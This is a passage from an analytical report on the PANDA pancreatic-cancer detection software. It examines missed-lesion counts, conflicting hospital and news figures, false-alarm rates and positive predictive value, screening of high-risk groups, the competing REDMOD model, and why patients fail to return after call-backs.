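Cao and colleagues looked for tumors that doctors had actually missed among the 20,530 consecutive patients from December 2021 and February 2022 on whom they tested PANDA and PANDA Plus. They ran the software between July and October 2022 and compared its results with each patient's diagnosis from the original visit and any later diagnosis made before the study.

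The original diagnosis reflected everything the doctors had learned at that visit, including from tests other than the plain CT. A lesion counted as missed only if the doctors had not found it by any of these means, which is a stricter standard than checking the radiologist's report alone. The software found 31 such lesions.

| Missed lesion | December 2021 | February 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
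| Ductal adenocarcinoma | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neuroendocrine tumor | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cancer that had spread from another organ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mucus-making growth in the ducts | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tumor next to the pancreas | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pancreatitis | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Cysts, including serous cystic neoplasms | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| **Total** | **26** | **5** | **31** |

The researchers counted five cancers among the 31, and 22 cases of cysts or inflammation. Three others were growths in the ducts, which can become cancerous, so finding them may help the patients.

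By the time the researchers ran PANDA on the December scans, doctors had already found eight of that group's 26 lesions, including the ductal adenocarcinoma, one of the five cancers. An alert at the original visit might have led to an earlier diagnosis of that cancer, but in the study the alert came too late to make any difference. The researchers invited the remaining patients for an MRI scan, but because of the pandemic only one came. This 57-year-old had a 1.5-centimeter neuroendocrine tumor, which surgeons removed with the aim of a cure. It is the only curative treatment that the article credits to the software.

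In the December group, the center's doctors had recognized 43 of the 44 ductal adenocarcinomas, the deadliest tumors, at the original visit. The center is a specialist hospital, and many of the 44 patients had probably come because someone already suspected cancer. Doctors at an ordinary hospital may well miss more of these tumors.

The study could also have undercounted the tumors that doctors missed. It ended between five and ten months after the scans, and it would have counted a patient as having no cancer if neither the doctors nor the software had found the tumor by then. Cao's teacher was diagnosed ten months after his lung scan.

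PANDA also failed to flag 28 known lesions in the December group, of which 25 were harmless cysts, most of them under a centimeter. The article's summary gives a sensitivity of 92.9% for all 20,530 patients, and news reports often repeat that figure, but it is hard to reconcile with these misses. The two groups had 345 lesions in total, so 28 misses would put sensitivity just below 92% even if PANDA Plus had missed none in February. The 92.9% presumably describes PANDA Plus on the February patients alone.

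News reports have given at least three versions of what the software found. Alizila says PANDA detected changes caused by pancreatic cancer in 31 patients whom doctors had missed, which wrongly counts 26 other lesions as cancers. BGR's *China's AI Is Detecting Pancreatic Cancer That Doctors Might Miss* correctly calls them lesions but reports only 26, the total for December alone, while describing a study of more than 20,000 patients. (The full study also had 26 lesions that were not cancer, but this is a coincidence.) 陈, in LatePost, writes of two overlooked pancreatic cancers. That matches the number of ductal adenocarcinomas, but doctors had found one of them before PANDA did.

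### Simeone's objection

Diane Simeone, a pancreatic surgeon at the University of California San Diego who did not take part in the research, told Wang that some of the tumors PANDA caught in the 2023 study should have been "super obvious" to well-trained radiologists. She thought the tool might be more useful to trainees than to experienced specialists.

A radiologist who examined the pancreas carefully might have spotted the two ductal adenocarcinomas that doctors missed among the 20,530 patients. Both were at stage T2, meaning two to four centimeters across. Without help, the average reader noticed four out of five lesions on plain CT. Only 14 of the 108 ductal adenocarcinomas in the reader studies were under two centimeters.

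But an obvious tumor is just as dangerous as a subtle one if nobody reports it. Simeone's objection weakens the claim that PANDA finds tumors people cannot see, but not the more modest claim that it finds tumors they overlook. It also doesn't explain why all 11 pancreas specialists in the first reader study did worse than the software. Some tumors can be obvious to specialists while others on the same kind of scan are not.

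Simeone also acknowledged that PANDA could be a valuable backstop in hospitals that are short of specialists, because skills vary from one center to another. This fits the reader study, in which PANDA most helped readers who did not specialize in the pancreas and brought residents close to the specialists' level. The study couldn't test whether it would do the same for a general radiologist with a full day's work.

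A trial led from Zhejiang may give a better answer. According to its registry record, researchers sort radiologists by years of experience, then randomly assign them to write reports on current patients with or without PANDA Plus's results. A separate listing gives a planned size of one million participants and a completion date of October 31, 2026. Cao and colleagues put the prevalence of ductal adenocarcinoma at 13 per 100,000 adults, which would mean about 130 cases among a million people, and probably more among hospital patients. If the group with the software reports clearly more confirmed cancers than the other group, the difference will be a direct estimate of how many tumors radiologists miss in ordinary work.

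### Ningbo's running totals

Most of the numbers in the news coverage come from the Affiliated People's Hospital of Ningbo University, and they are hard to reconcile. In March 2025 Qian reported six early cancers among 40,000 patients. A few months later, the AI-generated summary attached to Cui (2025), *AI-Powered Early Screening Brings New Progress in Fighting King of Cancers*, gave seven early cancers among more than 30,000 people. None of the seven patients had typical symptoms of pancreatic cancer. In November 2026 凤凰网 was still presenting a total of eight cancers as current, long after the hospital had announced much higher totals.

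| Date | Scans or people | Pancreatic cancers | Early-stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 21, 2025 | 40,000 people | | 6 | Qian |
| End of March 2025 | Over 30,000 people | | 7 | Cui |
| Undated, published November 2026 | Over 40,000 people | 8 | 6 | 凤凰网 |
| January 2026 | Over 180,000 scans | About 24 | 14 | Wang |
| Early August 2026 | Over 240,000 scans | 84 | 43 | 夏 |

None of these figures is a count of tumors that doctors missed. Qian adds that only two of the first six early cancers were not visible in routine examinations. Zhu Kelei told Wang that "several" of the patients' scans had raised no alarm before PANDA flagged them. If the proportion among the first six had held, that would be about eight of the 24. Yet by April 2026, 郜 and 张 were describing all 24 as overlooked lesions.

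Some of the Ningbo patients would have received a diagnosis without the software. If each of the 180,000 scans had come from a different person aged 50 to 74, about 31 of those people would have developed pancreatic cancer within a year, at the national rate for that age group. The actual mix of patients is unknown, and some people will have had more than one scan, but a total of 24 cases is not by itself evidence that PANDA found cancers doctors would have missed.

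The last two rows of the table show an unusual jump that no available source explains. Between January and August 2026, the total rose by about 60 cancers while the hospital analyzed only about 60,000 more scans. That is one cancer per 1,000 scans, compared with one per 7,500 before.

The hospital may have changed what it counts. The January total may have left out patients whose cancer doctors already knew about or suspected, while the August total may include everyone with a confirmed cancer whom the software flagged. Figures from the hospital in Jiaxing that treated Fang give this some support. 央广网 reported 27 confirmed pancreatic cancers there from just over 90,000 patient scans in half a year, or about one in 3,300. Ningbo's August total gives a similar rate, about one in 2,900, so the January total seems to be the unusual one.

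A backlog could account for part of the rise. Wang reported that the hospital did not have enough staff to contact every patient who needed follow-up, so some people flagged in 2025 may not have been diagnosed until 2026. The hospital has also opened a clinic for the early detection of pancreatic cancer, which may attract people who already have symptoms or a family history. A change in counting seems the most likely main cause, because the backlog and the clinic would need to have very large effects to raise the rate more than sevenfold. The hospital could settle this by publishing, for each of the 84 patients, the first radiology report's findings on the pancreas and whether anyone suspected cancer before the alert.

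## False alarms, and whether to check everyone or only people at high risk

Jin Gang, a pancreatic surgeon at Changhai Hospital in Shanghai and a co-author of the article that introduced PANDA, explained the problem of false alarms to 郜 and 张. Each year 12 to 15 people in every 100,000 develop pancreatic cancer. If an algorithm found all of them with a specificity of 99%, which Jin considers remarkable for medical AI, screening 100,000 people would find 12 cancers and wrongly flag nearly 1,000 people. Jin said his team could not accept that many false alarms, so it worked even harder on specificity than on sensitivity.

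Cao and colleagues made a similar estimate for PANDA Plus, using 13 cancers per 100,000 adults and a specificity of 99.9%. They expected the software to find 11 of the 13 and wrongly flag 100 people. The table compares their estimate with the same case at Jin's specificity of 99%.

| Per 100,000 people | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers present | 13 | 13 |
| Cancers found | 11 | 11 |
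| False alarms | 1,000 | 100 |
| Positive predictive value | 1.1% | 9.9% |

Higher sensitivity would barely reduce the share of alarms that are false. If the software found all 13 cancers at 99% specificity, the positive predictive value would rise only from 1.1% to 1.3%. Small differences in specificity matter more when the software is widely used. 凤凰网 reports that DAMO Academy's cancer software, which includes PANDA, has served people more than 20 million times. Across that many scans, a specificity of 99% would produce 180,000 more false alarms than one of 99.9%.

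### Where the 92.9% and 99.9% come from

PANDA's reported sensitivity of 92.9% and specificity of 99.9% are for detecting any pancreatic lesion, including harmless cysts, and no single version of the software achieved both on all 20,530 patients in the test. In November 2026 凤凰网 was still presenting them as results on patients with pancreatic cancer.

| | December 2021 | February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
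| Software | PANDA | PANDA Plus |
| Patients | 16,420 | 4,110 |
| Patients with a lesion | 179 | 166 |
| Sensitivity for any lesion | 84.6% | Probably 92.9% |
| Specificity before adjustment | 99.0% | About 99.8% (estimate) |
| Specificity after adjustment | 99.5% | 99.9% |

Retraining left sensitivity unchanged, so it does not explain the higher sensitivity in February. The mix of lesions is a more likely reason. The category of mainly harmless cysts, which PANDA often missed, accounted for 33% of the lesions in December and only 9% in February. The 92.9% figure may even be too low for ductal adenocarcinoma, the deadliest cancer, because PANDA correctly identified 42 of 44 cases (95.5%) in December.

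The 99.9% specificity warrants more caution because it excludes some false alarms. In December PANDA flagged 156 people who had no pancreatic lesion, a specificity of 99.0%. A team of specialists reviewed these false alarms and decided that 80 of them showed another abnormality in or near the pancreas that a radiologist ought to look at. Leaving those 80 out of the calculation raised specificity to 99.5%. The researchers adjusted the February figure in the same way to get 99.9%.

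The adjustment is defensible for judging the software. A radiologist may be glad to learn about a swollen bile duct, and counting that alert as a plain mistake would be harsh. But a patient who is called about possible pancreatic cancer and turns out to have a swollen bile duct has still had a false alarm, so the unadjusted count is better for estimating how many people a hospital will worry.

The February result also rests on very few false alarms, because a rate of 0.1% among the 3,944 patients without a lesion is about four people. The table's estimate of 99.8% is based on the assumptions that PANDA would have wrongly flagged 1% of these patients, the same rate as in December, and that PANDA Plus cut those roughly 39 false alerts by 80%, to about eight.

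Specificity also varied by type of patient. It was 99.8% among the 9,429 people in the December group who had come for a checkup, which means about 19 false alerts. The other 137 or so must have come from the roughly 7,000 emergency patients, outpatients and inpatients, a false alert rate of about 2%. Scans of people who are already ill presumably show more things that can look like a pancreatic lesion. The researchers also excluded 12% of the original December patients and 15% of the February ones, for reasons such as poor image quality, abdominal injuries and earlier treatment for abdominal cancer. A hospital that runs the software on every scan will get alerts from patients like these too.

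### 1,400 alerts in Ningbo

Results from everyday use at the Affiliated People's Hospital of Ningbo University provide a check on these estimates. Wang reports four totals for November 2024 to about the end of 2025.

| | Number | Share of all scans | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans analyzed | 180,000 | | |
| Alerts | 1,400 | 0.78% (1 in 129) | 0.78% |
| Alerts that doctors judged to need follow-up | 300 | 0.17% (1 in 600) | 21% |
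| Pancreatic cancers | About 24 | 0.013% (1 in 7,500) | 8% |

The cancers found in Ningbo came to about 13 per 100,000 scans, which happens to be the rate Cao and colleagues assumed. Their estimate implies about 111 alerts per 100,000 scans, but Ningbo had nearly 780. About 1.7% of the alerts, or one in 58, led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with the predicted 10%.

Much of the difference comes from what each figure counts. The 10% estimate covers only alerts for ductal adenocarcinoma, but the software also flags cysts, inflammation and other tumors. Many of those alerts correctly identify a lesion, so they lower the share of alerts that lead to a cancer diagnosis without lowering specificity. In the December group, PANDA flagged about 307 people for a lesion of any kind, or 1.9% of everyone scanned, but only about 75 for ductal adenocarcinoma. Ningbo's 0.78% is low compared with that 1.9%,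 although the Shanghai center specializes in the pancreas and sees more lesions than most hospitals.

Some of Ningbo's alerts must also be the kind that the adjustment removed from the published figures. The hospital counts scans rather than people, so a patient with a harmless cyst who was scanned three times could account for three alerts. Wang does not say which version of PANDA the hospital uses or how many of the 1,400 patients had a real lesion, so the size of each effect is unknown.

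The totals give a rough lower limit for the software's specificity. If every alert that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis is counted as false, the software gave about 1,376 false alerts in 180,000 scans, a specificity of 99.2%. After the doctors' review, 276 people without a confirmed cancer remained, a specificity of 99.85%. The software and the doctors in Ningbo together came close to the accuracy that news reports attribute to the software alone.

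These ratios depend on the January count of cancers, which may have left out patients whose disease doctors already knew about. If the higher rate in the hospital's August total had applied to the first 180,000 scans, there would have been about 63 cancers, and 4.5% of alerts would have led to a cancer diagnosis, still less than half of the predicted 10%.

### Goenka's objection

Ajit Goenka, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, told Wang that reducing false alarms was crucial. He wrote that hundreds of people in Ningbo may have "faced the terror of a potential pancreatic cancer diagnosis" and gone through expensive, invasive tests, only to learn that they were healthy. Goenka leads research on a competing approach, but his concern is common. Wang also cites researchers who want more data on whether finding cancers early is worth the false alarms and unnecessary tests.

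His figure of "hundreds" is possible but close to the upper limit. Doctors dismissed about 1,100 of the 1,400 alerts, and those patients may never have been told about them. That leaves about 276 people without a confirmed cancer. The short-staffed hospital did not reach all of them, and some of those it did reach probably had a cyst or inflammation that was worth knowing about.

Wang doesn't say how many patients had invasive tests, and Goenka said only that such tests were likely. Follow-up can start with a contrast CT or an MRI, which some people find unpleasant but which involve no more than an injection. A more invasive test is endoscopic ultrasound, in which a doctor passes a flexible tube with an ultrasound probe down the throat and may take a tissue sample from the pancreas with a needle.

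PANDA's developers can reply that doctors check every alert before anyone calls the patient. The December test partly supports relying on this check, since radiologists could easily rule out 70 of the 76 false alerts that remained after the adjustment.

But having a radiologist check each alert works least well for the tumors that make the software most valuable. A radiologist can dismiss an alert if the software has clearly mistaken a loop of bowel for a tumor. If the scan looks normal, the alert may be a mistake, or there may be a tumor that no person can see on plain CT. Cao Kai told 郜 and 张 that this dilemma causes great anxiety for the radiologist, who has to decide whether to make the call. Dismissing every alert that looks wrong would miss some hidden cancers, and in the reader studies radiologists did sometimes overrule PANDA when it was right.

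Cao's group is working on a generative model to help in such cases. It turns a plain CT into an imitation of a contrast CT, which could let the doctor see a faint pattern that the software may have detected. However, the imitation contains no new measurement of the patient, so it cannot confirm an alert as a real contrast CT can.

Another reply is that the scans already exist. This addresses the usual complaint that screening millions of people is expensive, but it does little to reduce the burden on the 276 people, which began when they were called.

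### The comparison with mammography

Cao and colleagues argue that a positive predictive value of 10% would be good for a screening test. They compare it with 4.4% for mammography for breast cancer, 3.8% for low-dose CT for lung cancer, and 3.7% for a stool DNA test for bowel cancer. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends all three.

The comparison sets a projection for PANDA Plus against results measured in large numbers of people for the other tests. The projection is also very sensitive to the assumed specificity. If specificity is 99.8% instead of 99.9%, the projected positive predictive value falls from 10% to about 5%, and at 99.5% it is about 2%. It drops below mammography's 4.4% once specificity is under about 99.76%. A study with about four false alerts among 3,944 people cannot establish specificity that precisely.

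Mammography's 4.4% is the share of women with cancer among those whose images a radiologist has judged abnormal. The comparable group in Ningbo is therefore the 300 patients whom doctors selected for follow-up, not the 1,400 whom the software flagged. About 8% of the 300 had cancer, so on this measure PANDA and the doctors together do at least as well as mammography. This result comes from actual use and supports the researchers' argument better than their projection does.

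Screening tests with similar false alarm rates can still differ in their balance of benefit and harm. Large randomized trials have found that mammography and lung CT screening reduce deaths from the cancers they look for. In *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review from Brussels, Khan, Belhaj and colleagues (2026) found no study showing that using an AI tool to detect pancreatic cancer had changed the stage at diagnosis, the rate of surgery or survival. The pancreas is also harder to reach with a needle than the breast, and surgery on it is more dangerous. Even a correct alert can lead to harm if the tumor would never have caused the patient problems.

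The researchers estimate that ten follow-up examinations in Shanghai cost between $1,264 and $1,685, depending on whether they are contrast CT, MRI or endoscopic ultrasound. That is the cost of confirming one cancer at a positive predictive value of 10%. Ningbo did 300 follow-ups for 24 cancers, or 12.5 examinations per cancer, which would cost roughly $1,600 to $2,100 at Shanghai prices. Without the doctors' review, each cancer would have required 58 examinations, costing about $7,400 to $9,800.

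The estimate allows for one examination per person and leaves out the software, doctors' time on 1,400 alerts, the staff who call patients, and repeat scans when the first result is unclear. Without those costs, even the higher figure seems modest for finding a deadly cancer. Cao and colleagues note that prices could be higher in Western countries and that the balance of costs and benefits needs further study. Khan and colleagues found almost no formal economic evaluations of AI for pancreatic cancer.

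### Raising the odds by choosing whom to test

Instead of reducing false alarms by improving the software, doctors can test people who are more likely to have the disease. The effect is easiest to see with odds, the ratio of people with cancer to people without it:

odds after an alert = odds before the alert × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

At 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, an alert multiplies a person's odds of having cancer by 90. In the general population, those odds start at about 1 to 7,700, so after an alert they are only about 1 to 85. Testing a group in which cancer is ten times as common improves the odds after an alert about as much as cutting the software's false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level.

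People who have recently developed diabetes are one high-risk group, because a hidden pancreatic tumor can disturb the control of blood sugar. The *Chinese Consensus on Early Screening and Surveillance for Pancreatic Cancer*, from the Pancreatic Disease Collaborative Group of the Chinese Society of Digestive Endoscopy, reviews the evidence. In one study, about 0.85% of people over 50 with new diabetes were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer within three years. Another study followed 18,838 people with newly raised blood sugar and found a three-year risk of 0.62%. On average, the diabetes appeared eight months before the cancer diagnosis.

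A score called END-PAC narrows the group further, using age, change in weight and change in blood sugar. In four studies combined, a score of 3 or more picked out 56% of the people who went on to develop the cancer and wrongly included 18% of those who did not. Among 10,000 people over 50 with new diabetes, about 85 would be diagnosed with the cancer within three years. The score would select about 1,830 people, including 47 of those 85, so 2.6% of the selected group would have the cancer, compared with 0.85% of the full 10,000.

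The table applies the same imaginary program, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, to 100,000 people from each group.

| Group | Cancers | Cancers found | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 13 | 12 | 1,000 | 1.2% |
| New diabetes, over 50 | 850 | 765 | 992 | 44% |
| New diabetes, over 50, high END-PAC score | 2,600 | 2,340 | 974 | 71% |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row, while the number of cancers rises 200-fold. The last two rows are optimistic estimates because they count every cancer diagnosed over three years as visible on the first scan. Even if only a third were visible, about one in five alerts among people with new diabetes would be correct.

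Because high-risk patients are more likely to have tumors, doctors can also use a more sensitive setting for them. Cao and colleagues suggest lowering PANDA's cutoff for these patients, which would find more early tumors but cause slightly more false alarms.

However, most people who get pancreatic cancer are not in these groups. In studies cited by the Chinese consensus, just over 25% of patients had developed diabetes in the one to three years before their cancer diagnosis. A program limited to people with new diabetes would miss nearly three-quarters of patients, and one that also required a high END-PAC score would reach only about one in seven. Including people with inherited risk would reach some more, but a Chinese study found a harmful inherited gene variant in only 9.3% of patients. Judging by the published accounts, neither Fang, who had a cough, nor the 65-year-old man with dizziness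 would have qualified. Qiu had diabetes, but it may not have been new, since he came for a routine diabetes checkup.

Computer models that select people for scans also make errors. Khan and colleagues describe one that predicts pancreatic cancer from the diagnosis codes in health records. Its area under the curve, a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, was 0.88, but it fell to 0.71 when researchers applied the model to another country's health system. In a 2026 analysis of 19 studies of such models, consistently fewer than 1% of the people flagged in the general population developed the cancer. These models may help choose whom to scan, but they are far too inaccurate to justify calling someone about cancer.

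### Screening advice in the United States and China

Official advice in both countries favors testing people at high risk. The US task force advises against routine screening for pancreatic cancer because the disease is rare and false positives can do harm, according to the commentary *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer*. The advice does not cover people known to be at high risk, such as those with two or more parents, siblings or children who have had the disease.

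The Chinese consensus likewise recommends against screening people who have no symptoms and are not at high risk, because the cancer is uncommon in China, nobody has reported a benefit from screening the general population, and screening can cause distress. It rates this recommendation as weak and the evidence as low-certainty. Its advice for high-risk groups is more detailed.

| Group | When to start |
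|---|---|
| At least two parents, siblings or children with pancreatic cancer | Age 50, or 10 years before the youngest relative's age at diagnosis, if earlier |
| Peutz–Jeghers syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk 132-fold | Age 35 |
| Harmful variant of the CDKN2A gene, which raises the risk 13- to 39-fold | Age 40 |
| New diabetes after 50, with a body mass index under 25 or unexplained loss of more than 3.6 kg in two years | At diagnosis of diabetes |
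| Inherited chronic pancreatitis caused by the PRSS1 gene | Age 40 |
| Mucus-making growths in the side branches of the pancreatic duct | When doctors find them |

For these groups the consensus recommends MRI, endoscopic ultrasound or both, generally every year if nothing looks wrong. It reserves CT for patients with a particular clinical reason and does not propose plain CT as a screening test. The panel agreed on its original advice in 2021, two years before the PANDA article appeared. Of its 53 members, 45 were gastroenterologists and only one was a radiologist.

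Neither country's advice settles whether software should read scans that patients have already had. Most objections to screening everyone concern inviting healthy people for a test and the cost of doing so. The American commentary also says doctors should order a dedicated CT of the pancreas when an earlier scan happens to show a widened pancreatic duct or a suspicious spot. A PANDA alert that a radiologist can confirm by eye would fit that advice, but one the radiologist cannot confirm is closer to a positive screening test in a healthy person, which the task force wants to avoid.

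### REDMOD, a model for high-risk patients

Goenka is the senior author of a study that takes the high-risk approach, which his team at the Mayo Clinic published in the journal Gut in April 2026. Their software is called REDMOD (Radiomics-based Early Detection MODel). Radiomics means measuring the texture and structure of tissue on a scan as numbers. REDMOD outlines the pancreas automatically and then, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), uses 40 of these measurements to look for changes that precede a visible tumor.

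BMJ Group, which publishes Gut, reports that the researchers collected abdominal CTs from 219 patients in whom radiologists had seen no sign of cancer but who were later diagnosed with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma. The scans dated from three months to about three years before the diagnosis. The comparison group was 1,243 people who had not developed the disease up to three years after their scans. HealthDay's *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage* (2026) reports that the researchers trained the model on 156 of the cancer patients and 813 of the others, and tested it on the remaining 63 and 430.

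REDMOD flagged 73% of the cancers in the test, typically 475 days before diagnosis, while radiologists flagged 39% on the same scans. On scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD flagged 68% and radiologists flagged 23%. These cases are harder than those in PANDA's main tests, where doctors had already found the tumors, so the results are better evidence that scans can reveal the disease long before doctors would normally diagnose it.

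REDMOD's specificity is much lower. Diagnostic Imaging reports 81.1% in the test, or about 81 false alarms among the 430 people without cancer. In two other groups without the disease, REDMOD correctly gave a negative result for just over 81% of 539 people and 87.5% of 80 people. Screening 100,000 ordinary adults would find nine or ten cancers and, at 81.1% specificity, produce about 18,900 false alarms, 19 times as many as in the example Jin found unacceptable.

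Mayo Clinic says REDMOD is intended for scans taken for other reasons, particularly in high-risk patients such as those with new diabetes. Even among these high-risk patients, most alerts would be false. If 2.6% of them developed cancer, as in the group with new diabetes and a high END-PAC score, only about 9% of REDMOD's alerts would be correct, close to the 8% of follow-ups in Ningbo that led to a cancer diagnosis. A false alarm from REDMOD might also be harder to resolve, because the model is meant to detect changes that appear before a tumor is visible. A normal follow-up scan would not prove the alert wrong, and the patient might face repeated scans for years.

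The test does not reproduce real screening either. About one person in eight in the test set later had cancer, far more than in any of the groups in the table above. Khan and colleagues note that the study looked back at patients whose outcomes were already known, and that nobody has yet evaluated the model on new patients at realistic cancer rates. The researchers matched patients with and without cancer by age, but according to BMJ Group their average ages were 69 and 64. The pancreas changes with age, so REDMOD could be partly measuring age rather than cancer.

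A trial called AI-PACED is meant to fill this gap. According to Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment*, the trial enrolls people based on risk scores and new diabetes, follows them with repeated CTs that REDMOD analyzes, and records false alarms and clinical outcomes. In China, the Zhejiang trial of PANDA Pro could do something similar for opportunistic screening. TrialX lists its planned enrollment as 100,000 people, about the number in Jin's example.

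### Changhai's high-risk group and risk tiers

Changhai Hospital, where Jin and Cao Kai work, is pursuing both approaches. Its study *Artificial Intelligence-based Early Screening of Pancreatic Cancer and High Risk Tracing (ESPRIT-AI)* began in December 2020, with a planned enrollment of 5,000 people aged 50 to 75. Participants must have a diabetes diagnosis from the past three years, a parent, sibling or child with pancreatic cancer, an inherited syndrome that raises the risk, or chronic pancreatitis. Every year they fill in a questionnaire, have laboratory tests and get a detailed MRI or CT of the pancreas. Doctors use endoscopic ultrasound to examine anything suspicious.

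These entry rules are looser than the Chinese consensus, which requires two affected relatives instead of one, and low weight or weight loss in addition to new diabetes. Looser rules admit more people but lower the participants' average risk. If participants have about the same risk as people with new diabetes in general, doctors should expect 31 to 43 cancers among the 5,000 within three years, compared with fewer than one in a single check of 5,000 ordinary adults.

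For opportunistic screening, the hospital is using what Jin calls a "brake system." He told 郜 and 张 that the software sorts patients into low risk and medium-to-high risk, and that doctors combine this with a liquid biopsy, a blood test for traces of a tumor. The aim is to save limited resources for the patients who most need attention, but Jin gave no results.

In the 2023 article, Cao and colleagues put the specificity of such blood tests, known as liquid biopsies, at more than 99% and their sensitivity for early pancreatic cancer at roughly 50% to 60%. PANDA Plus would flag 111 people among 100,000, of whom 11 would have cancer. If all 11 cancers were early and the two tests made their mistakes independently, the blood test would clear 99 of the 100 people without cancer but miss about five of the 11 cancers. A hospital that followed up only positive blood tests would therefore spare nearly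 everyone without cancer a needless examination, but it would miss almost half of the cancers the software had found. It could avoid that by examining people with a positive blood test first and still calling back the rest.

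## What happens between an alert and a diagnosis

Before an alert from PANDA leads to cancer treatment, a doctor has to decide that it deserves action, the hospital has to reach the patient, and the patient has to come back for tests, which have to confirm a tumor that surgeons can remove. Fewer patients remain after these steps. In Yuhang, a district of Hangzhou, a DAMO Academy platform that looks for several diseases marked about 3,400 people's scans as high-risk and 10,500 as medium-risk between May and October 2026, according to Hangzhou Daily's *一次CT多种疾病同步筛查* (2026). Doctors confirmed 130 cancers and other critical illnesses.

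Of the 84 pancreatic cancers in the Ningbo hospital's August total, 38 led to an operation intended to cure the patient, 夏 reports. The hospital classed 43 of the 84 as early-stage, so at least five patients with an early cancer had not had such an operation. They may have been too frail for surgery, refused it or still been waiting.

### From review to surgery

Hospitals use the software at different stages. In Ningbo, Zhu Kelei and his team review the scans it marks as high-risk, often after the patient has gone home. Qiu got his call three days after his checkup. According to BiotechHunter's listing, radiologists in the large Zhejiang trial of PANDA Plus see the software's result beside the scan before they write the final report. The finding then goes into a report the patient is already expecting, so nobody has to phone later to explain why a normal report was incomplete.

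A patient who returns usually has a contrast CT, an MRI scan or an endoscopic ultrasound. A normal result on one of these does not always mean the alert was wrong. Xu Jin, a gastroenterologist in Jiangsu province, told 紫牛新闻 that contrast CT and MRI can miss very small tumors (*体检指标异常，98岁老人查出早期胰腺癌*, 2026). An endoscopic ultrasound probe, pressed against the stomach wall next to the pancreas, can detect some of them.

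Xu was describing a 98-year-old patient whose case involved no AI but shows the later steps. A checkup had found raised levels of two tumor markers in his blood. Anesthetists first had to judge whether he could safely be sedated, since he had heart disease and had had a stroke. The ultrasound then showed a 2.1-centimeter lesion, and doctors guided a needle around blood vessels to take a tissue sample from it. Within 24 hours a pathologist had identified ductal adenocarcinoma. Specialists in surgery, cancer and nutrition offered the family a choice between removing the tumor and implanting radioactive seeds in it. The family chose surgery, and he recovered well.

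Some patients have surgery without a biopsy beforehand, so their full diagnosis comes after the operation. Chen describes no biopsy between the contrast CT and the operation for the 75-year-old Shanghai woman with the widened duct.

### Fewer than one in ten return in Jiaxing

Jiaxing Second Hospital, which treated Fang, began using PANDA in November 2024 in a trial led by Jin Gang. The software checks plain CTs from checkups, outpatient clinics, the emergency department and the wards. In its first six months it processed more than 90,000 scans, and doctors confirmed 27 pancreatic cancers and 109 other pancreatic lesions. Sixteen patients had surgery. 央广网 does not say what the surgeons removed, but it classes neuroendocrine tumors as non-cancerous. Fang is therefore probably one of the 109, and his operation one of the 16. If so, at most 15 of the 27 cancer patients had had surgery.

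Fang's surgeon, Shen Yiyu, said that fewer than 10% of patients returned when the hospital tried to call them back. Most thought the call was a scam, as Fang nearly did. Response has also been low outside Jiaxing. When Cao and colleagues invited 18 patients with newly found lesions for an MRI in 2022, only one came, although the pandemic explains much of that.

Such a low return rate removes most of the possible benefit. Cao and colleagues projected that PANDA Plus would find 11 cancers per 100,000 adults. If one in ten of those people returned after being called back, about one would be diagnosed.

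It also makes the accuracy of the alerts very hard to estimate. If r is the share of called patients who return, then:

share of called patients with cancer = r × (share among those who return) + (1 − r) × (share among those who stay away)

Suppose a hospital calls 300 people, 30 return, and 3 of the 30 have cancer. The cancer rate is 10% among those who returned, but among all 300 it could be anywhere from 1%, if nobody who stayed away has cancer, to 91%, if all of them do. It would be 10% only if both groups had the same rate, and they may well differ. Patients in pain have more reason to return than those who feel fine, which would make 10% too high. The hospital could narrow the range by looking for later cancer diagnoses in the records of the people who never came.

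The return rate also casts doubt on whether call-backs led to all 136 of the lesions found in Jiaxing. If they did, the hospital must have called more than 1,360 people, or about 1.5% of scans. In Ningbo, doctors thought only 0.17% of scans needed follow-up. Jiaxing's doctors may act on alerts much more readily, but it seems likelier that many of the patients didn't need a call because they were already on a ward or seeing a doctor who could order more tests. Some of them would have received the same diagnosis without the software.

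In response, Shen's team wrote a special text message and obtained an officially registered hospital landline for the calls. If a patient still refuses, they keep calling and assign a staff member to follow the case. 央广网 does not report the return rate after these changes. Shen said the problem went beyond doctors' ordinary work and that he hoped more people would work on it. In Yuhang, family doctors do the follow-up, and patients may be less likely to mistake them for scammers.

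### Staff, computers and trust in Ningbo

The Ningbo hospital does not have enough staff to contact everyone who needs follow-up, Zhu told Wang. Three hundred patients in a little over a year is only about five a week, but the calls take up the time of people who are hard to replace. Zhu, who heads the pancreatic department, contacted Qiu himself. Somebody also has to review the other 1,100 alerts, and a patient who doesn't answer or doesn't believe the caller needs more than one call.

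The hospital's aging computers have trouble handling the amount of data the software produces, and PANDA froze several times when Zhu tried to open it. Such problems are probably common, since Jin told 郜 and 张 that his team had spent much of the past year fitting the system to different hospitals' computers and routines, which he called an enormous engineering job.

Distrust may be harder to fix than either. Wang writes that widespread corruption in Chinese medicine has eroded trust in doctors, and Zhu said some patients may refuse to return because they suspect the hospital of trying to make money. Calling from a registered landline helps with patients who doubt that the caller is from the hospital, but not with those who think the hospital is inventing a tumor to sell tests. A free follow-up scan might persuade some of them, but the hospital would have to pay for it, and opportunistic screening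 was supposed to avoid that cost.

### When the radiologist sees nothing

Cao Kai's dilemma is whether to call the patient when a radiologist finds nothing on a flagged scan. The reader study on plain CT allows a rough estimate of the odds. On plain CT, the average reader noticed about 80% of real lesions and wrongly reported one in about 7% of healthy people. Suppose that 10 of 100 alerts are correct. At those rates, the radiologist would see something suspicious in 14 scans, and 8 of those patients would have a real lesion. Of the 86 patients whose scans looked clear to the radiologist, 2 would have a lesion.

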